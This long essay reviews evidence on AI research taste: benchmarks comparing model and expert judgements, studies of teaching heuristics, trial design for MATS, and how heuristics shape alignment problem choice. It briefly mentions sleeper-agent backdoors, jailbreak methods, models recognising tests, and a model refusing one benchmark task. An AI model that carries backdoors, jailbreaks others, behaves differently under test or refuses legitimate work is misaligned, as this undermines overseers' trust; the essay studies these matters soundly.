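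Baig and colleagues concluded that models perform worse than human researchers. A commenter objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements while the models had not. Someone replying for the team conceded that it might be fairer to say that models perform worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The researchers' original 53% isn't a fair comparison with Fable 5's 60% either, because the 53% includes the close calls that the benchmark leaves out.

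These scores date from August 2026 and don't cover later models such as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

### Training AI on contested judgements

A company could use expert preferences to train a model as well as to test it. The company would show the model two proposals, have it predict which one the expert preferred, and adjust it after each mistake. What the model learns would depend on why the experts disagree.

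Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each expert independently finds it with probability *q*. Two experts then agree with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

If they agree 53% of the time, *q* is about 62%, and if they agree 68% of the time, *q* is 80%. In this case, a company can remove much of the error by collecting more opinions. With *q* at 62%, a majority of five experts is right about 72% of the time, and a majority of 25 is right nearly 90%.

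This doesn't work when experts want different things. If six out of ten care most about novelty and four care most about tractability, the model will learn to favour novelty whenever the two conflict. Asking a thousand experts would only measure the split more precisely. The minority's taste would have little influence on the model's choices, even if the minority was right.

More opinions also don't help if the experts share a mistake, because a model trained to predict their answers will learn the mistake too and could still get a perfect score on the benchmark. Such a model resembles the human simulator in the vault problem, which outputs what people would believe instead of what is true.

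A perfect score on the benchmark also would not show that a model had learned a whole field's taste, because one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of individual researchers' scores, the models often looked for simple patterns, such as which techniques each person liked. The examples helped some models but not others.

A company might save money by having another AI model make the judgements, but this could introduce a new bias. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers gave AI-written and human-written research proposals similar scores, around 3.5. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI-written ones an average of 4.47 and the human-written ones 3.59. A model trained on Claude's scores could score higher by writing more like an AI.

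### Can experts predict which idea will work?

Judgements can be checked against results, which don't depend on anybody's opinion. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. Both methods in a pair had been tested in the same paper on the same benchmarks. They removed the results from the descriptions and asked which method had won on more of the benchmarks.

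They recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text. Five of the researchers judged each of 45 pairs, on topics they had published on or at least read about widely. Each judgement took about nine minutes.

The majority of the five experts picked the winner in 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), about as often as a coin toss would. Because the sample is small, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. Choosing the best-performing expert on each topic raised the figure to 60%, but Wen and colleagues identified those experts using the same 45 pairs, so 60% probably overstates their accuracy.

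The experts matched their own group's majority 75.1% of the time, but this doesn't show that they agreed strongly and were still wrong. In a group of five, at least three people always match the majority, and five people tossing coins would match it about 69% of the time on average. The 75.1% means that two experts chosen at random agreed on between 55% and 63% of pairs, which isn't much higher than the first figure in Baig and colleagues' study.

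Wen and colleagues also trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers. It picked the winner in 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%), only seven more than the experts' majority, so this comparison by itself is weak evidence that the model is better. But the model was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs. Without the training, it did no better than chance.

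The training worked only when the model learned directly from the results. When Wen and colleagues trained it to write out reasons before each prediction, using explanations it had produced itself, its accuracy was 48%. Those explanations were probably poor, so this doesn't show that good judgement can't be put into words. But the model did learn to predict results without any written rules.

All these pairs came from published papers, so they leave out most ideas that failed completely. Wen and colleagues therefore tried the model on 33 unpublished comparisons, and it got 21 right, or 63.6%. With so few comparisons, the result could be due to chance.

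Later work also suggests that records of past experiments can improve predictions. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used more than 2,600 such records from nine research settings. They found that giving a model knowledge drawn from these records could improve its ranking of new experiments more than switching models or having it reason longer.

### What happens when people carry out the ideas

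Wen and colleagues asked experts to compare methods from papers. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested judgements made earlier, when an idea is only a written plan. They already had expert ratings of ideas for new ways of prompting language models, with some ideas written by human experts and others by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then assigned ideas at random to 43 researchers, who carried out 19 from people and 24 from the model.

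The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the main method. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, scored the projects out of ten, with separate scores for how well the method worked and for the project overall.

| Ideas and measure | Average before | Average after | Correlation between the two |
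|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |

Before anyone carried out the research, reviewers preferred the AI's ideas to the human ones. Afterwards, the AI's ideas scored lower, though that difference could be chance. The AI's scores fell much more than the human scores, and this is unlikely to be chance.

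The correlations matter more than the averages for judging research taste. For human ideas, the correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.02, so the ideas reviewers expected to work best did no better, on the whole, than those they expected to work worst. The average effectiveness score for these ideas hardly changed because the reviewers' overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

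These correlations are very uncertain because they are based on only 19 and 24 ideas. The true correlation for human ideas overall could be above 0.5. Reviewers also differ in how they score, which would weaken the correlation even if the first set of reviewers had real insight. The later scores are still opinions, although by then the reviewers could see whether the method had worked.

Si and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to find out what had changed. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed the method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. One called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" and said a good paper depended entirely on the experiments. Afterwards, nearly all reviewers discussed the results, and many noticed weak comparisons or heavy computing requirements that earlier reviewers had missed. For six of its ideas, the AI had proposed expensive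 studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. Leaving out those six ideas didn't change the main result.

### How far this applies to alignment

Some alignment research closely resembles the work in these two studies. For example, a researcher can compare two defences against harmful requests by running both and counting the failures. Alignment was one of Wen and colleagues' five topics, and six of the 43 projects that people carried out concerned safety. Alignment researchers who make this kind of prediction from a short description are probably not much better at it than the experts in these studies.

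Alignment researchers may also have had less chance to improve their judgment, because many of their choices get slower feedback. Researchers in language processing struggled to predict which method would beat its rivals, even though they often find out within weeks.

But a proposal's value doesn't always depend on whether a method outperforms others. The "sleeper agents" experiment was important partly because safety training sometimes failed. An expert could have been right that the experiment was worth running without knowing how it would turn out. Neither study tested this kind of judgement. They also mostly compared respectable ideas with each other, so experts may be much better at rejecting bad ones.

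Somebody could test alignment researchers' judgement more directly by carrying out the proposals that Baig and colleagues' panel scored. With two people working for four months on each, all 50 proposals in the benchmark would take about 33 years of labour. A random sample would take less work, and AI agents could do much of it. Other researchers would have to judge the results without knowing the original scores, and some of them would need to wait a few years to see which results people had used.

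### Other measures of good research

Because such tests are expensive, people who want to measure research taste in AI models often use a substitute. TastyBench, which Parv Mahajan and colleagues published on LessWrong in 2025, has models rank finished papers and uses citations as the measure of good research. Citations are easy to collect and don't depend on a small panel. But popular topics and well-known authors also attract more citations, so a model could do well by learning what gets attention in the field.

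*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* (July 2026) has models propose ablations for safety papers. An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a method to see whether it matters. The study judges the proposals against the research that people actually did. A model that has seen a paper could remember the answer, so the study tries to identify memorised papers. A commenter found it hard to trust the results because the study listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised a paper that came out two months after the model did. Even without memorisation, a model would lose credit for proposing a better experiment that the original researchers hadn't thought of.

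*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a similar standard for whole fields. It gives models the literature up to 2025 and compares their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models chose many of the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers gave the lowest marks to ideas that no human paper shared. Those ideas may have been bad, but reviewers from the same fields may also prefer familiar ones. Si and colleagues' results are another reason to doubt reviewers' predictions of which ideas will succeed.

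Conceptual work may have no result to compare researchers' judgments with. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) have experts rate objections to a written position rather than decide which conclusion is right. The experts rate, among other things, how central and how strong each objection is and whether its claims are correct.

One of their examples concerns whether you can derive what someone ought to do from facts alone. The argument's premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection, that the first premise already contains an "ought", fails because that premise only reports what she believes. Three raters gave this objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better objection is that the second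 premise hides the "ought", since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they should. The same raters gave this one 0.95, 1 and 1.

This is close to the breaker's job in builder/breaker, and experts seem to agree about it fairly well. By August 2026 the dataset had 1,461 objections. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that disagreement among experts limits even an ideal model to about 85, and the best models still scored well below that.

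The experts had a detailed rubric, and the dataset includes some plainly bad objections, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Emery Cooper also rated all but 16 of the objections, so a model's score largely measures agreement with one person. And an expert who can recognize a strong objection doesn't necessarily know whether the position it attacks is worth another year of work.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) again use results as the measure. They give a model or a human expert a fixed problem, such as making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model or expert chooses the experiments, and a separate AI agent writes the code and runs them. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the model gets a multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks. On the other seven, its multiplier was 2.25 relative to the best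 human attempt at each (95% interval 1.16 to 4.29).

Steinhardt and Perez try to teach the skill of choosing informative experiments, and on these tasks an AI model now does this better than the experts. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, for their quick feedback and clear scores. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that Baig and colleagues tested, which may partly explain why the results differ. Models may also be better at choosing experiments than at choosing problems, or researchers' opinions about problems may be too inconsistent for any model to predict well.

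## Does teaching heuristics make people better at solving problems?

Nobody appears to have taught a heuristic to some alignment researchers but not others and then compared their work. People in the community have tried easier checks on themselves, and researchers elsewhere have run proper experiments on similar habits.

### CFAR's survey of its participants

*2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) surveyed people who attended CFAR's four-day workshops in 2014 and early 2015. Of the 196 people who completed a survey about a week before their workshop, 135 completed a second one about a year later. Keys reports each change as an effect size, *d*, which is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation of the pre-workshop scores. An effect of 0.45 would move someone from the middle of the original group to about the 67th percentile.

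| Measure | Effect size | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| How often people find a technique that works | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| A reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Useful conversations | 0.02 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Thirteen of the 24 measures improved by a statistically significant amount. You would expect only about one to do so by chance, so the participants' answers did change. But nearly all of these measures are self-reported.

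The reasoning puzzle is an exception. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop 34% got this right, and afterwards 43% did. So that no one could answer from memory, Keys asked half the participants before the workshop and the other half after it, which left about 61 people in each group. With groups this small, the true change could be anything from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 26. He also tested for three other reasoning errors, but the participants didn't clearly make them in the first place.

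The study had no comparison group, so Keys checked for alternative explanations in other ways. Conscientiousness normally rises by about 0.03 a year at this age, far less than the 0.24 rise in the study. People who waited longer between surveys didn't improve more, which is evidence against steady improvement unrelated to the workshop. If everyone who skipped the second survey had stayed the same, the effects would be 69% as large, and the largest effect in the table would fall from 0.45 to 0.31.

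He said less about people who sign up when their lives are going unusually badly and would have recovered anyway. He asked CFAR's staff whether participants tend to arrive at a high point or a low point in their lives. Five replied, with answers from −4 to +3 on a scale from −10 to 10, and all stressed that they were guessing.

CFAR had run a small randomised trial in 2012, admitting only some applicants and surveying both groups a year later. The people it admitted gained more confidence in their ability to handle problems and became more emotionally stable, but Keys warned that a small trial with many measures can easily produce false positives. CFAR had also rated people's reasoning in interviews, but it dropped this measure because the ratings were unreliable. It didn't write up the full results at the time, which Keys later called a mistake. CFAR decided against randomising the larger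 study because it would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

The largest effect Keys reports, 0.48, is for a single question about how often people think in advance about obstacles and how to get past them. CFAR teaches a technique for this called "Murphyjitsu", after Murphy's law that anything that can go wrong will.

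You make a plan, then imagine the deadline has passed and it has failed. If that wouldn't surprise you, you ask what probably went wrong, change the plan to prevent it, and imagine the failure again. Suppose a researcher plans to spend a month having people label conversations as honest or deceptive. She imagines ending the month with a useless dataset, and her first thought is that the labellers disagreed about what counts as deception. So she has two people label the same 50 conversations before she pays for the rest. She keeps revising the plan until she can no longer think of a likely way for it to fail.

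Keys himself puts less weight on this result than on others of similar size. The workshop persuades people that planning for obstacles is a good idea, so they may give themselves a higher score afterwards without planning any differently.

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised a version for teams, the "premortem". In 2007 he wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. He cited experiments by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989), who counted and classified the reasons people gave but didn't check whether those reasons were correct. People gave longer explanations when they treated the outcome as certain, and it made little difference whether they imagined it in the past or the future.

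Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem by having 178 people read a university's plan for a flu epidemic and randomly assigning them to a premortem, another way of criticising the plan, or a comparison group. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than the other methods did. That is useful if people start out overconfident, but it would be harmful if the plan was sound. Nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment can't show whether a premortem makes plans more likely to succeed.

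This is still fairly close to one part of research, because a researcher also has to notice how a project might fail before spending months on it. It's less like choosing a project, because both methods start after somebody has a plan.

### Puzzles as practice for research

Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong's software and posts there as Raemon, thinks people learn slowly on hard problems because they seldom find out whether they thought well. In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), he proposes starting with exercises that have definite answers and working towards ones that look more like research. He began with *Thinking Physics*, a collection of puzzles that need little mathematics:

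1. Work on a puzzle until you are 95% sure of the answer.
2. Check the answer, then work out how you could have solved the puzzle better.
3. Grade yourself mainly on whether you learned something about how to think.
4. Pick the next puzzle for what it is likely to teach you.

He also occasionally asked whether he was getting better at the puzzles and whether he was getting better at his job. The second question is the important one, but he had tried the method for only a couple of weeks and said it was too early to tell.

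One reader tried it on Snakebird, a puzzle game whose bonus levels they had once failed to beat. After playing about 30 ordinary levels while paying some attention to how they were thinking, they beat all six bonus levels in about three days. To their surprise, they quickly forgot solutions, sometimes within minutes, so they had probably learned something more general than the moves. But what they learned may apply only to Snakebird, and anyone who plays 30 levels of a game should improve at it.

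Another commenter thought the whole approach unsuitable for a young science, because a physics puzzle comes with a question already formulated, while the hardest part of early research is finding out what to ask. That can mean staying confused for years with nothing to show anyone. The commenter feared that researchers trained to want clear feedback would abandon unclear questions, or replace them too soon with precise ones that miss the point. A third person guessed that practice on problems with known solutions mostly helps with other problems of that kind.

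Arnold agreed that physics puzzles were inadequate. He replied that he was proposing a way to train people, and that they shouldn't choose their research by how quickly it gives feedback. He thought many alignment researchers were already drifting towards machine learning experiments because the results came quickly, and that the only alternative on offer was to follow your curiosity for years and hope you had good taste. He wanted people to learn to invent better forms of feedback for vague questions. He said he would probably give up if six months of work hadn't produced much better exercises than the physics puzzles.

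His reply addresses the fear about what people will choose to work on, at least if they remember the distinction, but it doesn't show that anyone can practise finding a question. An exercise for that would need a way to tell good questions from bad ones within hours, and experienced researchers can't reliably tell them apart even for four-month projects.

### Nine wrong predictions

Arnold's later exercises focused on planning. In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024), he describes asking people to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* by writing out a complete plan and giving each step a probability before playing.

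He ran this separately with three junior alignment researchers. Each studied a level and decided that it looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. Each gave the assumption about a 70% chance, tried the plan and failed. Each did this three times, and all nine predictions were wrong. The only sign that anyone learned from the failures was that one researcher lowered the estimate to 60%.

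If those 70% estimates had been accurate and independent, nine failures in a row would happen about once in 50,000 times (0.3⁹ ≈ 0.00002). So the three were almost certainly overconfident about these levels. But the levels were at the edge of their ability, and two of them were new to the game. People may judge better on subjects they know.

A later group, which included more experienced people and several pessimists, did better overall. One made a correct plan at the first attempt, and another failed but had estimated a suitably low chance of success. A third gave each of three attempts about a 50% chance and failed all three, running into kinds of errors they hadn't imagined. A perfectly calibrated person would fail all three one time in eight, so the estimates may have been sound. The participant still came away doubting whether long-term planning works at all.

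Arnold concluded that people slip into believing whatever would make their plan work, and that alignment researchers should worry about doing the same with assumptions they can't check. He lists several ways the game differs from research. A designer has made sure each level has a solution, often a deliberately counterintuitive one, and the player finds out at once whether a plan worked. Nobody measured whether the participants planned better afterwards, so the exercise exposed a mistake but didn't test whether training helps. Arnold says he doesn't yet have a result that shows "okay this clearly helps".

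### An hour of forecasting training

Training does reduce this kind of overconfidence, at least in forecasting. In 2011 the US intelligence community began a four-year tournament in which volunteers put probabilities on world events, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned more than 2,000 volunteers to different kinds of training or to none, and to work alone or in teams. The most useful training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for common biases. Both this training and working in a team made forecasts more accurate.

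Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) examined the training over all four years. It took less than an hour, and people who received it had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those who didn't. A Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. In its simplest form, somebody who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event occurs, which is (1 − 0.7)², and 0.49 if it doesn't. Arnold's three researchers scored nearly 0.49 on average, and would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every time.

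This is the best evidence in favour of teaching habits of thought. The organisers assigned the training at random, the sample was large, and answers could be checked against what actually happened. An improvement of 10% is modest, equivalent to lowering an average score from 0.20 to 0.18, but the training took only an hour.

Forecasting uses a skill similar to the one researchers need when they estimate how likely each part of a project is to fail, as Jacob Steinhardt's ordering method requires. But forecasters get a clearly worded question with an answer due by a fixed date, and nobody asks them to decide which questions matter. Even the skill of estimating probabilities may not transfer. Arnold became well calibrated on general-knowledge questions within a couple of hours of practice, but found that this didn't help much when he made predictions about things he cared about.

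### Schoenfeld's seven students

*Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance* (Schoenfeld, 1979) reports the experiment closest to Pólya's advice, which is also the smallest. Schoenfeld recruited seven science and mathematics students at Berkeley and randomly chose four to learn five heuristics: draw a diagram, look for a pattern in small whole numbers, argue by contradiction, try a similar problem with fewer variables, and set subgoals.

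All seven spent the same time on the same 20 practice problems over two weeks and read the same solutions. The four also saw notes showing where each solution used a heuristic, and practised one heuristic per session, while the other three got the problems in mixed order. Everyone took a test of five problems before the practice and a different one after it. Schoenfeld counted how many each student solved completely:

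| Group | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Taught | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Taught | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Taught | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Not taught | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Not taught | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Not taught | 2 | 1 | −1 |

If the teaching had no effect, the chance that the four taught students would have the four largest gains is 1 in 35, because there are 35 ways to choose four people out of seven. The final scores alone are weaker evidence, because two of the taught students finished with two solved problems, the same as two of the untaught students. Those two taught students had gained more because they started from zero.

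One of the test problems shows what the training did. The students had to prove that for any positive numbers *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*,

(*p*² + 1)(*q*² + 1)(*r*² + 1)(*s*² + 1)/(*pqrs*) ≥ 16

The algebra quickly gets messy with four variables, but with one you only need to show that (*x*² + 1)/*x* is at least 2. This is true because (*x* − 1)² can't be negative, so *x*² + 1 is at least 2*x*. The original expression is four such fractions multiplied together, so it is at least 2⁴, or 16. Three of the four taught students solved the problem this way. None of the three students in the other group did, although one came close after noticing for herself that the practice solutions often reduced the number of variables.

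In Schoenfeld's study, the students who weren't taught heuristics had read four solutions that began by trying small whole numbers. They could recall some of the practice problems nearly word for word, yet none of them tried small numbers when the test called for it. Schoenfeld concluded that teachers should name and explain heuristics, because students rarely work them out from examples. This supports the alignment community's habit of naming heuristics. It also suggests that a fellow can watch a mentor solve many problems and still miss the method if the mentor never mentions it.

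But during the test, the taught students kept the list of heuristics in front of them, and every five minutes the experimenter told them to stop and look at it. One student ignored the list and calculated until the first reminder, then found the right heuristic and solved the problem. Schoenfeld thought several of the group's solutions depended on these reminders. A supervisor who asks every week whether a student has tried a simpler case may be doing something similar, but people who learn a heuristic from a forum post have nobody to remind them.

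Teaching contradiction and subgoals produced no clear benefit. Schoenfeld decided that "subgoals" was a convenient name for a whole class of different skills, and that it had been naive to expect students to learn them from a few problems. In later lecture slides, *Learning to Think Mathematically*, he breaks even "exploit an easier related problem" into six steps. The solver has to think of using the heuristic, know which version to use, come up with some easier problems, choose the right one, solve it, and use the answer. If a student manages each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, she completes all six only 53% of the time. At 80% per step, the figure is 26%.

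Heuristics are also only part of what good problem solvers have. Schoenfeld's 1992 review, *Learning to think mathematically*, lists four other components: knowledge, monitoring your own progress, beliefs and feelings about the subject, and the practices of the field. It cites research on chess masters, who can glance at a position from a real game and rebuild it almost perfectly, but do no better than novices when the pieces are arranged at random. Their advantage comes partly from recognising some 50,000 familiar arrangements. If research taste works the same way, general advice will do little for somebody who doesn't yet know the subject.

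The 1979 problems were much harder than the exercises in most earlier studies, but still far from open research. Each had a solution a student could find in about 20 minutes. Schoenfeld had also picked problems that one of the five heuristics would solve, whereas a researcher doesn't know whether any heuristic on the list will work.

### What a fair trial would need

MATS could test whether teaching builder/breaker improves research by randomly choosing half of its fellows to learn the method. The other half would spend the same number of hours on the same problems, without the roles or the name, much as in Schoenfeld's study. If the hours weren't equal, any difference might come from extra practice. A test some weeks later, with no reminder of the method, would show whether fellows use it on their own. The scorers shouldn't know which fellows learned the method, and MATS should announce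 its main measure in advance so that it can't choose the most favorable of 24 measures afterward.

It would also need enough people. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*² ≈ 15.7/*d*²

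where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power.

| True effect (*d*) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.4 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.8 | 25 |

If MATS split the 120 places in its summer 2026 cohort into two groups of 60, a trial would have 80% power only for effects of about half a standard deviation or more. It would have about a 59% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations, and about a 20% chance of detecting one of 0.2. Most of the changes in CFAR's survey were smaller than 0.4, even though people were rating themselves. A null result from one cohort would therefore be weak evidence that teaching heuristics doesn't help, but two cohorts would provide the 196 people needed to detect an effect of 0.4 with 80% power.

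Unreliable scoring again raises the number of people needed. If half the variation in scores comes from differences between graders rather than between fellows, a true effect of 0.4 shrinks to 0.4 × √0.5, or about 0.28, and each group needs 196 people. This is a serious problem when experienced researchers agree about proposals barely more often than chance. Having several people grade each piece of work helps, as does testing everyone beforehand. If the first score correlates with the final one at 0.5, adjusting for it cuts the required number by a quarter.

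Fellows can also easily pass a named heuristic on to one another. If many people in the comparison group learn it, the difference between the groups will shrink. To reduce this, MATS could assign whole streams instead of individuals, but fellows in the same stream resemble each other, so each adds less information. With five fellows per stream and a correlation of 0.1 between their scores, each group would need 40% more people, or about 137.

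Arnold sketched a design that avoids the difficulty CFAR had with turning people away. Over a few months, everyone works through hard problems from several unrelated fields in random order, and records predictions about whether each approach will succeed. If the training transfers, people who reach a problem late in the programme should do better on it than people who reached it early. Volunteers have less reason to object because everyone gets the training. He also wanted a control group outside the programme.

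The hardest choice is what to measure. For builder/breaker, MATS could spend an afternoon giving fellows proposals that contain errors known to a few experts, and count how many real errors they find and how many false ones they report. For heuristics about experiments, it could use Jaffe and Sherburn's test, which measures how much computing power a person's chosen experiments need to reach a given result. Each fellow might need a week or two for this, so a trial could take about six months from first lesson to results with one cohort, or a year with two.

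Neither measure covers the choice of a research problem. To test that, MATS would have to let both groups choose their own projects, then wait at least two or three years after the programme ended to see whose results other researchers reproduced and used. By then AI agents may be doing most of the work the fellows were learning to do, in which case the findings would no longer apply to how most people do research.

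## How do heuristics affect which problems are taken seriously?

Two researchers can choose different problems from the same list because they use different heuristics. Suppose the list has two problems. In the first, a language model misbehaves whenever it sees a secret phrase. In the second, a very capable AI thinks in concepts that people don't have, so nobody can tell what its plans would do.

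Two researchers can settle on different problems without either asking which is more likely to cause harm. One who wants a first result quickly will choose the secret phrase, because she can train a small model to have this fault and try a remedy the same day. One who uses builder/breaker will keep returning to the unfamiliar concepts, because the breaker needs only one plausible story of failure and almost no proposal rules this one out. The unfamiliar concepts therefore come to look like the central difficulty.

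These preferences can grow as a field trains newcomers. Suppose half of all mentors study problems that current models can exhibit, half study problems that they can't, and fellows work on their mentor's kind of problem. Within three months, 60% of the first group's fellows get a publishable result, compared with 30% of the second group's. If only fellows with results become mentors, the ratio of the first kind of mentor to the second doubles each generation. After three generations it is 8:1, so 89% of mentors study problems that current models can exhibit, even though nobody has argued that the other problems matter less.

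That could still be sensible, since working on a problem may not be useful until someone can make progress on it. People also choose heuristics to suit problems they already care about. Paul Christiano adopted his worst-case standard partly because he worried about methods that would stop working as systems became more capable. A link between a heuristic and a topic therefore doesn't show which came first.

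### Did three researchers converge on one problem?

In 2022 John Wentworth wrote that it was no coincidence that he, Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, had ended up working on essentially the same problem. He called it ontology identification, which means matching the concepts in an AI's model of the world to those people use, as the direct translator in the vault problem would have to do.

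Wentworth said the three had come to such problems by very different paths. He hoped the game tree exercise would bring newcomers to them sooner, as he thought builder/breaker had done for Christiano.

Agreement among three researchers that a problem is central is much stronger evidence if each reached that view independently. Suppose a good researcher has a 60% chance of settling on a problem if it is central and a 10% chance if it isn't. If three researchers settle on it independently, the odds that it is central are multiplied by 6³, or 216. If one settled on it alone and the other two followed, the odds rise only sixfold.

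The three were connected. MIRI had published on the problem since at least 2011, when Peter de Blanc wrote about what happens to an AI's goals when its model of the world changes. Christiano had collaborated with MIRI researchers years before he wrote about the vault, and Wentworth had taken part in MIRI's summer programme in 2019. They may well have followed different technical routes, but they had all heard from some of the same people that the problem was worth solving.

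Wentworth also chose his three examples after seeing where they had ended up. If 30 researchers picked at random from ten problems, each problem would attract three of them on average. To judge the convergence, we would need to know how many experienced researchers had settled on something else, including others who used builder/breaker. We would also want someone other than Wentworth to decide whether the three were working on the same problem, because their research looked quite different.

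The claim about speed depends on Christiano alone. His March 2021 account of his method already included the AI that simulates the world atom by atom and never forms human concepts. Since he was already thinking about the problem by the time he described the method, the published record can't show that the method led him to it. Builder/breaker would also favour this problem even if real systems turned out to have concepts much like ours, because the possibility that they don't is plausible enough to defeat a proposal. Alex Turner had this kind of case in mind when he objected that the method leads people to plan around speculative dangers.

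By 2026 much of the original theoretical effort had broken up. MIRI shifted from technical research to communications and policy in 2024, and Transformer reported in December 2025 that Christiano was head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But experimenters had taken up parts of the problem. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic published natural language autoencoders, a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text.

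*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) criticizes that method, arguing that users can't trace which part of the activity produced an explanation and that the component writing the explanations can make up thoughts the model never had. The human simulator in the vault problem has much the same fault. Builder/breaker had identified a difficulty that experimenters later faced, though this doesn't show that it was the most important one.

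### Interpretability before the change

Mechanistic interpretability shows how a different heuristic can redirect an established topic. Introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with Neel Nanda, Robert Wiblin said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

According to a genealogy of AI safety published on LessWrong in July 2026, the number of papers on mechanistic interpretability rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, or about 9.5-fold. Its count of all AI safety papers rose from 351 to 3,813 over the same years, or about 10.9-fold. The two counts come from different searches, so they can't be used to calculate interpretability's share of the field, but they give no sign that interpretability grew faster than the field as a whole.

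Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks the field gave interpretability far too much attention. Transformer quotes him calling the surge of interest "misguided" and attributing it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Anthropic's leaders did promote the subject. For example, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay called *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

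The evidence about grantmakers is weaker. The genealogy lists only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, and by its calculation the topic received about 37 times as much attention as that sum would predict. However, grant records omit the many interpretability researchers whom AI companies pay directly. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academic researchers quoted by Transformer, offered a more ordinary explanation in 2024: the events had free pizza, students needed advisers, and funders needed people to fund.

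Hendrycks also blamed "genius worship", particularly of Chris Olah, one of the field's founders. He had already left interpretability off a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021, so his criticism wasn't only hindsight. Many readers disagreed, and one argued that some people have far more influence on a field than others. That may be true, but newcomers can't tell from someone's influence whether that person has chosen the right problem.

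### Why Nanda's team changed direction

In late 2025 Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer entire neural networks. The team now starts from a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then looks for a proxy task to measure progress towards it. Researchers try the simplest methods first. They may explore out of curiosity, but they try to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is promising.

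The team gave several reasons. Models had become capable enough to show behaviour worth studying, such as recognising when someone is testing them. The researchers were also disappointed by the progress they and others had made in reverse-engineering, and found that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act over many steps.

Their main example was the sparse autoencoder, a tool they had studied for much of 2024. It rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list, in the hope that people can understand each feature. The team had measured how accurately the features reproduced the original activity and how few were needed. These scores improved, but nobody knew how useful the tool was at a given score.

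Tests on actual tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that a detector built from these features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly wrong. The tool was better at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as whether a model represents a person as someone it knows facts about. The team gave this research lower priority because the results didn't seem to justify the effort the field was putting into it.

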